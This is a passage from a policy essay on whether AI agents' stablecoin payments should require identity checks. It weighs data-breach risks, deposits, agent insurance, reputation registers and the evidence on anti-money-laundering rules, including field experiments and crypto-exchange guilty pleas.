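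In remarks from December 2025, which the SEC published as *Privacy in the House*, Peirce set out what that would require. She said the government learns at least as much from looking through someone's transactions as from walking through their home. She argued that officials should not treat a wish for privacy as a sign of guilt, or force an intermediary into a transaction just to have someone to regulate. The second principle would count against making facilitators collect names. She still wants the government to pursue criminals who use privacy tools. The speeches show that the position has support inside the government, but the SEC is not among the agencies writing the identification rule for stablecoin issuers.

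### When identity files leak

When a law makes firms collect identity documents, thieves can steal them. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. The breach affected 69,461 people and exposed names, home addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers whom the thieves later tricked.

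Five months later, the chat platform Discord reported that an attacker had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems and may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Discord had collected the documents to settle disputes over users' ages, not to comply with AML rules. But in both cases the documents leaked through customer support, where many people need access to them.

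Unlike a stolen card number, a stolen date of birth can't be replaced. In its comment on the GENIUS Act, Coin Center argues that stolen identity records are more dangerous when they include a wallet address, because the thief can then read the victim's payments on the ledger for years. A thief who knows people's home addresses and balances can also choose whom to rob. Crypto users call such a robbery a "wrench attack", after the tool a robber might use to make someone hand over a private key.

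The national figures Coin Center cites are less helpful. The FBI received 67,456 complaints about breaches of personal data in 2025 and 31,675 about identity theft, but these complaints cover data stolen from every kind of organisation. FinCEN found that 42% of the reports financial firms filed in 2021 involved suspicious activity related to identity. Coin Center takes this as evidence that criminals can easily fool document checks, but a supporter of stricter checks could cite the same figure.

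For agents, the risk depends mostly on how many firms have to store the documents. It would be greatest if every seller of one-cent data kept copies. A central register would add one very large target. Relying on the exchange that already checked the owner adds no new target, so this argument is much weaker against checks made where money enters and leaves.

### Who can't pass a check, and what it costs

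In the early 2020s the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. Coin Center cites an older World Bank warning that badly applied anti-money-laundering rules help to shut millions of poor people out of the financial system. It also cites the Financial Action Task Force's admission that its standards have contributed to the problem. Coin Center argues that the rules lead people with little time or money to give up on opening an account, while skilled criminals adapt.

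A developer without identity documents can use x402 today if a customer or a friend sends some USDC. Compulsory registration would prevent this. Nobody appears to have counted such developers. There are probably few now, but the number would matter more if people came to need an agent to use ordinary online services.

The payment company Stripe has charged $1.50 to verify one person's identity document. That is 150 times the price of the one-cent market data but only 3% of the $50 an owner might put in an agent's wallet. Cost is therefore an argument against repeated checks, but not against checking each owner once. Even for the student who spends three dollars a month on weather data, a single check would cost only half a month's budget. Checking a company costs more because someone has to find out who owns it.

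Coin Center asks the Treasury what these checks are for. An anonymous proof that the owner is not on a sanctions list might be enough to deter bad transactions, but tracing people requires someone who can connect the proof to a name, and Coin Center wants to know who that would be and under what legal process. The question applies to agents too, because several tools can deter cheating without tracing anyone.

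### Paying first and spending little

A seller often wants to know who a buyer is because the buyer might not pay. Prepayment removes that risk, as when an x402 seller waits for the payment to settle before doing the work.

The risk then passes to the buyer, who may pay and receive nothing. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until delivery, can share the risk more evenly. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes how this works in ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain. The buyer locks up the payment, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or return it. For a one-cent purchase, the evaluator would cost more than the data, so the buyer might as well risk the cent and avoid that seller in future if it doesn't deliver.

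Spending limits protect the agent's own principal. Stantchev's software can cap each payment, the total over 24 hours and the total paid to any one site. A thief who hijacks an agent with a $20 daily limit can take at most $20 a day, provided the thief can't change the settings. But spending limits don't cap the damage an agent can do to others, because the clinic's losses don't depend on what the agent paid for its servers. Neither tool sets aside any money for a victim.

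### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit does set money aside. Call the deposit D, the gain from cheating G, and the chance that a cheat forfeits the deposit p. Cheating doesn't pay when the expected loss is larger than the gain:

pD > G

Suppose a seller can take $50 (G) for a dataset and never deliver it, and cheated buyers can prove their case half the time (p = 0.5). With a deposit of $100, the seller expects to lose 0.5 × $100 = $50, exactly what it gains, so the deposit has to exceed $100 to make cheating unprofitable. If buyers could prove only one case in ten, it would have to exceed $500.

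Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working version. Despite the name, it is a deposit. The company that provides an agent posts it for the benefit of the agent's user:

1. The provider writes a promise that a program can check, for example that an email assistant will write only to listed recipients. It fixes a payout for a breach and locks a reserve in a smart contract.
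2. Software records the agent's actions. After each one it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints. If the record is missing or altered, the provider loses.
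5. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. If not, the provider receives the bond.

Step 4 fills a gap in provenance obligations, because an operator who holds the logs gains nothing by losing or altering them. The scheme still depends on the provider having installed the recording software honestly and on the agent being unable to tamper with it.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system found a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after changes that made the agents record permissions and actions in a fixed format. If cheating providers forfeited their deposits at those rates, deterring a provider from cheating for a $50 gain would take a deposit of more than about $79 before the changes and $63 after. But the system also wrongly reported breaches 6.7% of the time before the changes and 7.4% after, so an honest provider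 could lose its deposit too. Cheating would therefore increase the chance of forfeiture only by the difference between the two rates, which raises the required deposits to about $88 and $69. The chance of forfeiture would be lower in practice than in the tests, because a user has to notice the breach and file a claim.

The gain also has to include everything the cheat can take before losing the deposit. A $100 deposit deters a seller from taking 26 cents from one buyer, but not from taking 26 cents from each of 1,000 buyers in the same minute, which gains $260. In an example from Hua and colleagues, the reserve covers ten payouts, so the eleventh successful claimant would have to wait until the provider added money, which a dishonest provider would not do.

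### Why a buyer gets more from a deposit than the clinic

The buyer of the $50 dataset can tell from the price roughly how much the seller could gain by cheating, knows at once that nothing arrived, and can agree with the seller beforehand on who receives the deposit. The clinic has none of these advantages. The owner of the agent might have saved $50 by not testing it properly, while the clinic lost $40,000 in bookings and has one chance in a hundred of proving which agent was responsible.

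| | Buyer of the dataset | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain from cheating or carelessness | $50 | $50 |
| Chance of forfeiting the deposit | 50% | 1% |
| Deposit needed to deter | More than $100 | More than $5,000 |
| Victim's loss | $50 | $40,000 |
| Share of the loss that this deposit covers | All of it | One-eighth |

The deposit needed to deter an owner depends on what the owner gains, while the deposit needed to compensate a victim depends on what the victim loses. The gain and the loss are often about the same in a sale, but in an accident they can differ by a factor of hundreds, and a deposit can't deter an honest mistake. The clinic may also have no right to claim the deposit. In the scheme that Hua and colleagues built, only someone who took part in the agent's session and registered as a claimant can claim.

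Larger deposits would help the clinic and let people with savings stay anonymous, but they would again exclude people without savings. A $100 deposit equals 33 months of the student's spending on weather data, and a $5,000 one would end the project. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead deposit computing credits and forfeit them for breaking a contract, but someone would still have to buy the credits.

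### Reputation as a deposit that an agent earns

A seller with a good reputation has something to lose even if it has put down no deposit. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a seller can either keep serving customers honestly or cheat once, take what they have entrusted to it, and start again with a poor reputation. It stays honest if the income it would lose by cheating, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what it could take.

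In a simplified example, a seller can gain $50 by cheating and then take a new identity for free, but it would lose $2 a week for the ten weeks it takes to rebuild its reputation. It cheats because the gain exceeds the $20 loss. A deposit can make up the difference. If the chance of forfeiture is 50%, the deposit has to exceed $60, because $20 + 0.5 × $60 = $50. Without the reputation loss, it would have to exceed $100.

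Gatta and colleagues add two complications. A better reputation attracts more business, so it also increases what the seller could steal. A deposit makes honest trading more expensive, which can affect how hard an honest seller works.

ERC-8004, the best-known public reputation system for agents, provides little of this discipline. It is a standard for registers on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and it went live in January 2026. By mid-May its registers listed more than 170,000 agents and held over 150,000 reviews. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can review it without having bought anything, and an owner can evade this ban by opening another wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that 99.3% of the reviews on Base, which had most of them, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had made the kind of USDC transfer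 that x402 uses.

The register's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract puts almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. Since 1,552 × 99.9 is about 155,000, a single rating of −155,000 would bring the average to about zero. Submitting a review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Capping ratings at 100 would make manipulation harder but still very cheap. To raise an agent with ten ratings from an average of 80 to 90, an owner needs ten fake ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents in total.

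Many reviewers do seem to be working together. The study flagged 90.6% of those on Base because they shared an original source of funds with other reviewers. That figure may be too high, since unrelated customers of one exchange could also share a source. But the largest groups often gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no rating.

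*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends some remedies that don't require names. The register could require proof of payment with each review and use the median instead of the average. The paper also recommends limiting each principal's influence, however many wallets they have, which requires a way to tell which wallets belong to the same principal. It suggests tracing the wallets' funding or asking for an attested identity. A proof-of-personhood credential might be enough, but a reputation system that requires one can no longer admit everyone without a check.

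Even an honest reputation system mainly helps future customers. The cheated buyer gets nothing back when the seller's score falls. The clinic was never a customer and would not have checked the score.

### Insurance needs to know whom it covers

Insurance can pay for losses far larger than any one owner's deposit. Suppose one agent in 10,000 causes $40,000 of damage each year. An insurer could cover the damage by charging each owner $4 a year plus its own costs. The student would pay about a ninth of what the weather data costs each year and would not have to lock up $5,000. The clinic could recover its whole loss if the policy covered harm to third parties.

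*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that businesses run by agents post collateral on a blockchain or buy automated insurance, so that others can trust them without relying on the courts. However, its example of insurance in practice involves an identified company, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software and had its agents certified under a standard called AIUC-1. The certification involves simulated attacks and gives insurers a measure of the risk.

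An insurer has good reasons to want the owner's name. If owners can stay anonymous, those whose agents have already caused damage can return as new customers at the ordinary price, which will raise premiums for careful owners. An owner could also use an anonymous agent to damage their own property and then claim as the victim. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm. In some countries, compulsory motor insurance pays the victim anyway, and the insurer then recovers the money from the driver, but it can recover the money only if it knows who was driving. Insurance for agents might therefore still require an identity check, with the insurer holding the name.

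Insurers also lack the data to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk from advanced agents as largely unpriced. Nearly half of the underwriters it surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their customers manage AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reports mature controls on autonomous agents. According to the paper, insuring the largest harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, will probably require special institutions and government support. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier work on insurance and deposits for agents does not explain how to estimate losses, and tries to estimate them from records of agents' behaviour. The owner most likely to harm the clinic is also unlikely to buy insurance if it is voluntary.

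### Duties on sellers of dangerous services

The hosting company could have protected the clinic without knowing the owner's name. It could have limited the traffic a new customer's servers could send to any one address, and switched the servers off when the clinic complained. A law could require such precautions of businesses whose services can do serious damage, while exempting sellers of weather data.

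Where precautions are not enough for a particular service, the law could require identification for that service only. The EU does this with some chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Members of the public can buy them only with a licence, if at all, and the seller has to check it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would cover many agents that rent servers from abroad, but it would not affect the forty purchases by the woman looking for a clinic.

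This is still compulsory identification, though for a small share of purchases. It could miss dangerous purchases that look ordinary, since a phishing gang rents the same kind of server as a florist. Shops that sell stolen passwords will also ignore any legal duty.

A duty on the seller can help victims of an honest mistake, such as the clinic, recover their losses, which a lost reputation does not. If the hosting company broke that duty, the clinic could sue a business with a known address and probably more money than the agent's owner. But the clinic would have to bear the loss itself if the company took every precaution the law required and the owner remained anonymous.

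## Have customer identity checks reduced financial crime?

If the law had made the agent's owner prove their identity, the clinic would have someone to sue. Supporters of identity rules also expect owners to take more care when a court can find them, so that fewer clinics lose their booking systems. The ideas that identification exposes wrongdoers and deters them both come from banking, where governments have tried them for decades. US banks have kept customer records for investigators since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to spread anti-money-laundering (AML) rules abroad, and the United States tightened its customer checks after the attacks of September 2001.

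Critics say anti-money-laundering (AML) rules have achieved little. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports on a review of the evidence by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who found no sign that AML laws have deterred laundering. The dispute is mainly about how often a name on file helps to catch someone, what that costs and whether criminals change their behaviour. Most research covers AML rules as a package, so it can't isolate what the identity checks contribute.

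### How much criminal money authorities take

The critics' best-known evidence is the tiny share of criminal money that authorities intercept. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite two official estimates of that share: 0.2% from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2016. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated it at less than 0.1% and added that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

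*The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pol's calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal income, or 0.1%. By the same calculation, banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. Pol concedes that the calculation uses "a broad brush".

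Pol's figure of $3 trillion for criminal earnings is the least reliable number, because criminals don't report their income. A common estimate of laundered money, 2% to 5% of the world economy, goes back to a 1998 speech by the head of the International Monetary Fund. In an economy of about $100 trillion, that is $2 trillion to $5 trillion, so the $3 billion that authorities take would be between 0.06% and 0.15% of it. But even if criminals earned only a tenth of what Pol assumes, authorities would still be taking just 1% of it.

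The amount recovered is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as a recovery. Judge and Kashyap quote figures from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, for cases in which the main suspect appeared in a firm's AML filings. Over three years, these cases led to $7.7 billion in seizures but only $225 million in forfeitures, in which the owner permanently loses the property. The seizures average about $2.6 billion a year, which is close to Pol's figure for the whole world.

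The cost estimates come mainly from surveys by LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools. Its survey for 2022 put the worldwide cost at $274 billion, up from $214 billion in 2020. That total covers all of financial firms' spending against financial crime, including money they might spend anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Judge and Kashyap point out that anti-money-laundering (AML) work is hard to separate from the rest of a bank's compliance work. The true cost of AML rules could be well below $300 billion and still be many times what authorities recover.

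### Why seizures don't measure deterrence

Identity checks can reduce crime without increasing the amount or share of criminal money that police seize, so seizure figures alone can be misleading. Suppose criminals in one country earn $100 million a year and the police seize $1 million of it. New identity checks then make half of the crimes too risky to attempt. Criminals now earn $50 million, and the police, who are no better at finding it, seize $500,000. Crime has halved, but so has the amount seized, and the share seized is still 1%.

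Judge and Kashyap point out that large seizures don't show that a country's rules work. Authorities might seize large sums under ineffective rules simply because so much dirty money is passing through. Pol's cost comparison has a similar flaw, because it counts recovered money as the only benefit and leaves out any crime that the rules prevented.

The seizure rate therefore can't show that identity checks fail to deter crime, though it suggests that criminals who have already made money from a crime will probably keep it. To be deterred, they would have to fear something other than losing the money, such as prison, or find laundering so slow and expensive that the crime is no longer worthwhile.

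### What investigators get from the records

A stronger argument for the rules is that they help investigators. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies. According to Judge and Kashyap, 72% had used anti-money-laundering (AML) reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018, and a majority at every agency had used them to start or assist new ones. IRS investigators said the main suspect appeared in an AML filing in over 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution.

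The 83% figure doesn't show that the filings solved those cases. Firms file so many reports, including routine ones on cash transactions over $10,000, that a suspect could easily appear in one by chance or after the investigation had begun. The survey is better evidence, but it asked investigators whether they used the reports, not whether a case would have failed without them.

People who fear exposure sometimes change their behaviour. In 2009 the IRS offered lower penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 came forward under this and related programmes and paid over $11 billion. Judge and Kashyap see this as a sign of how valuable a well-run system can be and of how much money had escaped the existing one. They have no doubt that AML rules deter some crime, but think the system falls far short of what it could achieve. Their evidence that investigators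 use the records is much more direct than their evidence of deterrence.

More reports of suspicious activity haven't clearly led to more convictions. US firms filed just over 60,000 reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared the number of reports in each EU country from 2006 to 2014 with the country's average number of money laundering convictions over the following three years, both per 100,000 people.

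At first, more reports did seem to go with more convictions, though with diminishing returns. The researchers fitted a power law:

convictions = a × reports^b, with b below 1

If b were 0.5, for example, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions. But reports and convictions were both rising across Europe. Reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. When Jensen and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the common trend, they no longer found a relationship. Convictions did not tend to grow faster in countries where reports grew faster.

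One explanation is that regulators punish banks for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much. Banks that fear a fine therefore report anything remotely odd, and the serious cases get lost among the trivial ones. Economists call this "crying wolf". Jensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which US reports rose while laundering convictions fell, and Dutch reports fell while convictions rose. The original researchers attributed the difference to closer cooperation between Dutch regulators and banks.

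The EU result is limited because conviction figures are missing for some countries and years, and because a report can help convict someone of fraud or drug dealing without leading to a laundering conviction. The result is also weak evidence about identity checks themselves, since a bank can know exactly who its customer is and still send the police a useless report.

### What happens when a country tightens its rules

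Rich countries tend to have both stricter rules and less crime, so simply comparing countries with strict and lax rules would be misleading. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) avoids this problem by using the timetable of FATF inspections. The researchers present the study as the first comprehensive causal analysis of how AML standards affect economic activity, and they also test the effect on crime.

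The FATF and its regional partners inspect each country about once every ten years. They set the order at the start of each round, mostly repeating the previous order, so a sudden rise in crime or trade doesn't bring an inspection forward. Countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years between the inspection and the follow-up report, partly because a bad result can put them on a public list that deters banks and investors. Inspections therefore work somewhat like an experiment that introduces stricter rules at close to random dates.

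Fracassi and colleagues matched each inspected country with five others of similar wealth, population and past compliance that were not due for inspection at the time. They followed all six from two years before the inspection to four years after it. If laundering cases rose from 100 to 150 in the inspected country and from 100 to 115 in the other five, the estimated effect of the inspection would be an increase of about 30%, from 115 to 150.

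| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|
| Detected money-laundering cases | Up 31% |
| Corruption, bribery and fraud cases | No measurable change |
| Drug prices, overdoses and treatment | No measurable change |
| Human-trafficking offences, victims and convictions | No measurable change |
| Cross-border trade | Down 3.7% |
| Foreign direct investment | Up 8.1% |

The rise in laundering cases shows that governments can catch more launderers when they try. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may have occurred only because prosecutors work harder while inspectors are watching.

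The crime results are harder to interpret because stricter rules might both reduce crime and expose more of what remains. If fraud fell by 20% but the police's detection rate rose by 25%, recorded cases would stay the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The data are also noisy, and four years may be too short for criminals to change their habits.

The results on drugs are more informative because prices and overdoses don't depend on how many dealers the police catch. If laundering had become much harder, some dealers would probably have quit or charged more. Fracassi and colleagues found no sign of this. But dealers may have laundered their money in another country, in which case stricter rules at home would not affect the local price of cocaine.

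The study measures the effect of making existing rules somewhat stricter. During the inspection period, the average country's compliance score rose by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The score covers dozens of standards, only a few of which concern customers' identity. The comparison countries also had anti-money-laundering rules. Abolishing identity checks might increase crime a great deal even if tightening them slightly doesn't reduce it.

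Other research suggests that criminals respond to pressure on banks. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which stricter enforcement led criminal groups to deposit less money. The banks then had less to lend, so businesses with no connection to crime also lost credit.

### Asking for a company that nobody can trace

Identity rules can't deter anyone if firms don't follow them. In 2010 and 2011, three political scientists tested whether firms follow such rules by trying to buy shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. A criminal who hides behind a shell company can pass a bank's checks unless the bank finds out who owns it. FATF standards require that authorities be able to trace the owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up shell companies ask their customers for identification.

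For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and what documents the customer would have to provide. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what would make a firm more careful:

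| What the email added | How firms responded |
|---|---|
| A customer in government procurement from a very corrupt country | Fewer replied, and those that did asked for certified documents less often |
| Signs of a possible link to terrorism | Fewer replied, and fewer asked for identification |
| A reminder of the rules, or of penalties for breaking them | No more likely to ask for identification |
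| An offer to pay extra for anonymity | Far fewer asked for certified documents |

One firm told a customer with signs of a terrorist link that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

Firms in tax havens and poorer countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in tax havens reacted to emails that invoked international law.

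The likely reason is that rich countries had put pressure on tax havens but not on themselves. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment with a record of financial-secrecy laws in 61 countries and territories. Tax havens were far behind in 2000, but by 2015 many had stricter laws on paper than most large economies. Many countries, including the United States, did not regulate the firms that sold shell companies at all. In several countries that did, firms almost always asked for identification, which is the experiment's best evidence that identity rules can work if someone supervises the firms that have to apply them.

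Stricter laws have not been enough without that supervision. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules, early results showed no improvement worldwide and possibly a decline. The FATF's own president made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach", checking that firms filled in forms correctly without looking at the real risks.

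### The same question for 5,000 banks

*A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) cites a 2011 finding by Britain's financial regulator that a third of banks did not establish who really owned a corporate customer, even where the risk of money laundering was very high. There was already reason, then, to doubt that banks do better than company-formation firms, even though banks are much more closely supervised.

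For the new experiment, the researchers set up a dozen real companies and asked about 5,000 banks around the world for corporate accounts. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a 2021 draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that they sent 15,563 emails and received 3,532 replies (22.7%). The emails described the companies truthfully but did not reveal that they were part of a study.

The researchers randomly varied the company's home country, the content of the email and the stated business revenue. Low-risk companies came from Australia or New Zealand. Higher-risk companies came from tax havens or countries known for corruption, and the riskiest came from Pakistan, which banks were expected to associate with terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, while others included a demand for secrecy. The stated revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30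 million.

Under international rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely. Findley and colleagues found only small differences in how banks treated customers of different risk, although the 116 scholars they asked to predict the results had expected banks to be highly sensitive to it. The summary published with the data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk" but not to reward. Banks treated a customer with $30 million in revenue much the same as one with $500,000, which is evidence against the theory that they knowingly break the rules for profitable clients. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks may simply follow routines.

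When banks did react to a demand for secrecy or a link to Pakistan, they mostly refused the customer or didn't reply, and did not ask for more documents. That may keep some criminals out, but it also excludes honest customers because of their country and gives investigators no extra information.

The most worrying result for any identity system is that about a third of the bank replies that mentioned identity documents did not require the real owner's. The passport of the company's representative would have been enough. Anyone can hire a representative, and some professionals fill that role for hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. The bank would then have a genuine passport on file, but not the owner's.

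The experiment probably makes banks look somewhat worse than they are. It measured replies to emails rather than accounts opened, and a bank that was vague at first might have asked for more information before accepting any money. About three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message beforehand, so a failure to reply usually isn't evidence of caution. The researchers also asked for company accounts, which are harder to check than personal ones. By contrast, the student who buys $50 of USDC for an agent is the real owner of the money, and one document can prove who the student is.

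### What carries over to AI agents

The share of criminal money that banks intercept has little bearing on agents, because few people will use agents' small purchases to launder large sums. Moving $1 million in payments of 26 cents would take about 3.8 million payments, whereas a single stablecoin transfer can move it all. The money that paid for the servers in the clinic's case may not have come from crime. The clinic needs identity checks to leave a record that leads to the owner afterwards, and the best evidence for AML rules is that investigators use such records. However, this evidence comes from federal agencies with wide powers and large cases. It doesn't show that a private victim could use the records as well, or that their existence would make a careless owner test an agent properly.

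The effects on trade and investment are a better guide to what checks on small purchases would cost. Trade fell and investment rose, which Fracassi and colleagues attribute partly to the number of transactions. A foreign investor goes through one thorough check for one large deal, but a trading company faces repeated checks across many shipments. Agents would face this problem in an extreme form, because they make millions of payments worth cents each. This is another reason to check each owner once instead of at every purchase. Trade also fell less where a country's rules became more similar to its partners', so credentials that several countries recognise should cost sellers less than a separate system in each.

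Data sellers are more like the firms that sell shell companies than like banks. There are many of them, most are small, and nobody supervises how they identify customers. If each seller had to examine passports, some would probably skip the check, and a few would charge extra for skipping it. Under a system like the A-corp registry, their software would only have to look up a credential. But the banks' behaviour suggests that sellers who share liability may turn away unfamiliar customers instead of looking at them more closely.

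Software could fix some of the lax checking that the experiments found. A program that requires a valid credential will ask every customer for one, and a customer can't get around it by offering $25 unless the seller rewrites the program. But the software would only make the existing check more consistent. If the firm that issued the credential had checked a representative instead of the real owner, every seller's software would still accept it. For agents, that representative is the straw principal, and automation would let one such person serve as the named principal for thousands of agents.

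Automated monitoring could also make the crying-wolf problem worse. If facilitators had to report suspicious payments and their software had flagged one in a thousand of the 198.9 million settlements in Hodge's study, they would have filed almost 199,000 reports about payments worth $52.7 million in total. In 1996, US firms filed fewer reports than that for the whole economy. For payments by agents, it would be better to require firms to keep records that investigators can request after a harm than to require them to report every odd payment.

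Even a reliable check is easy to avoid if another firm doesn't make it. Judge and Kashyap argue that launderers tend to choose the channel with the weakest controls, so governments gain most by fixing the largest gap. An agent's owner who wants to stay anonymous needs only one place to get USDC without showing identification. The IRS supervises the US exchanges that are money transmitters, but Judge and Kashyap cite reports that this supervision is far from effective and enforcement is often late. Banks are supervised much more strictly, so their mixed record may be better than that of the exchanges where most agents' money enters the system.

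## Have crypto firms made the checks, and can payments bypass them?

Most agents' money comes from crypto exchanges, and for years some of the largest exchanges let customers trade without asking who they were. Three of them have pleaded guilty in US courts since 2023:

| Exchange | When customers could trade without identification | Penalty | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance (2023) | July 2017 to May 2022 | $4.3 billion | The founder resigned as chief executive, and Binance accepted outside monitors and agreed to leave the US market |
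| OKX (2025) | 2017 to at least early 2023 | $504 million | OKX must keep an outside compliance consultant until February 2027 |
| KuCoin (2025) | September 2017 to at least July 2023 | $297 million | KuCoin agreed to leave the US market for at least two years, and two founders gave up their roles |

### An email address was enough

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, for years let customers open an account and trade with only an email address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Binance began asking everyone for identification in August 2021 but let customers who had not provided it keep trading for another nine months. It never reported suspicious activity to FinCEN. It also had no controls to stop Americans from trading with customers in countries under US sanctions, and American users made more than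 $898 million of trades with users in Iran.

American officials were asking Binance questions early on, though the published documents don't say what started the investigation. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), Binance assured a US authority in May 2018 that it had no business operations in that authority's jurisdiction. In August 2019 it told a state regulator that it blocked users with American network addresses, when those users only had to declare that they weren't American. Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. If the findings are right, Binance kept serving unidentified customers for four years after an official first asked about its American business.

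OKX made identification optional for ordinary customers until late 2022. In April 2023 it still did not verify what customers typed in, so they could invent the answers. *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes an employee's advice to a potential American customer that month: "You could just put United Arab Emirates and random numbers for the ID number." Until early 2024, OKX also let some brokers trade for customers without naming those customers.

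Prosecutors used third-party transaction data to estimate that customers had moved more than $5 billion in suspicious or criminal money through the crypto exchange OKX. Claims Journal's *OKX to Pay $500 Million After Guilty Plea for Crypto Crime* (2025) reports that the exchange pleaded guilty to a single count of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The plea does not establish that OKX itself laundered money.

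According to the same office's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*, KuCoin employees repeatedly wrote on public social media that identification was not mandatory, sometimes in reply to people who had said they were in the United States. KuCoin introduced compulsory identity checks in August 2023, seven months before its indictment, but existing customers could still withdraw their money or close a position without identifying themselves.

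### Anonymity as a selling point

Paxful, a smaller platform where customers traded with one another, advertised its weak controls. In December 2025 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering law, promote illegal prostitution and transmit criminal money. According to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform pleads guilty to violating the travel act* (2025), Paxful made millions of dollars partly by moving cryptocurrency for fraudsters, extortionists and money launderers.

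In February 2026 a court ordered Paxful to pay $4 million, an amount based on what the company could afford, according to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform sentenced for violating the travel act* (2026). Such a fine does little to deter a firm that expects to have spent or paid out its profits before it gets caught. Prosecutors have also pursued the co-founders of the now defunct platform. One has pleaded guilty and the authorities have arrested the other, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Despite Changing Priorities, DOJ’s Money Laundering, Narcotics, and Forfeiture Section Enforces AML* (2026).

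The Canadian case against Cryptomus, a payments platform, is closer to the purchases an agent might make. In October 2025 Canada's financial intelligence agency fined the platform's operator 177 million Canadian dollars for failing to report suspicious transactions, including some connected to ransomware, fraud and child sexual abuse material. *Canada Fines Cybercrime Friendly Cryptomus $176M* (Krebs, 2025) describes earlier work by Richard Sanders, a blockchain investigator who spent several months signing up for cybercrime services and tracing customers' payments. He studied 122 services, including hosting companies that tolerate abuse, sellers of old email accounts and services that hide a user's location, and all of them used Cryptomus.

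Krebs published those findings ten months before the fine but does not say they prompted it. The findings show that an outsider with no legal powers could identify the firm by buying things and reading the ledger. An AI agent could buy the same services, and the payment firm would be well placed to notice a pattern across many small purchases. Cryptomus was legally required to report such patterns but did not.

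### Did the firms lack the means to check?

The large exchanges could have made the checks. OKX's managers could have followed the example of an affiliate, OKCoin, which had registered with FinCEN and served American customers. Software for spotting suspicious transactions was available, but OKX did not use it adequately or consistently until about May 2023. Binance and KuCoin eventually required identification from millions of customers and stayed in business.

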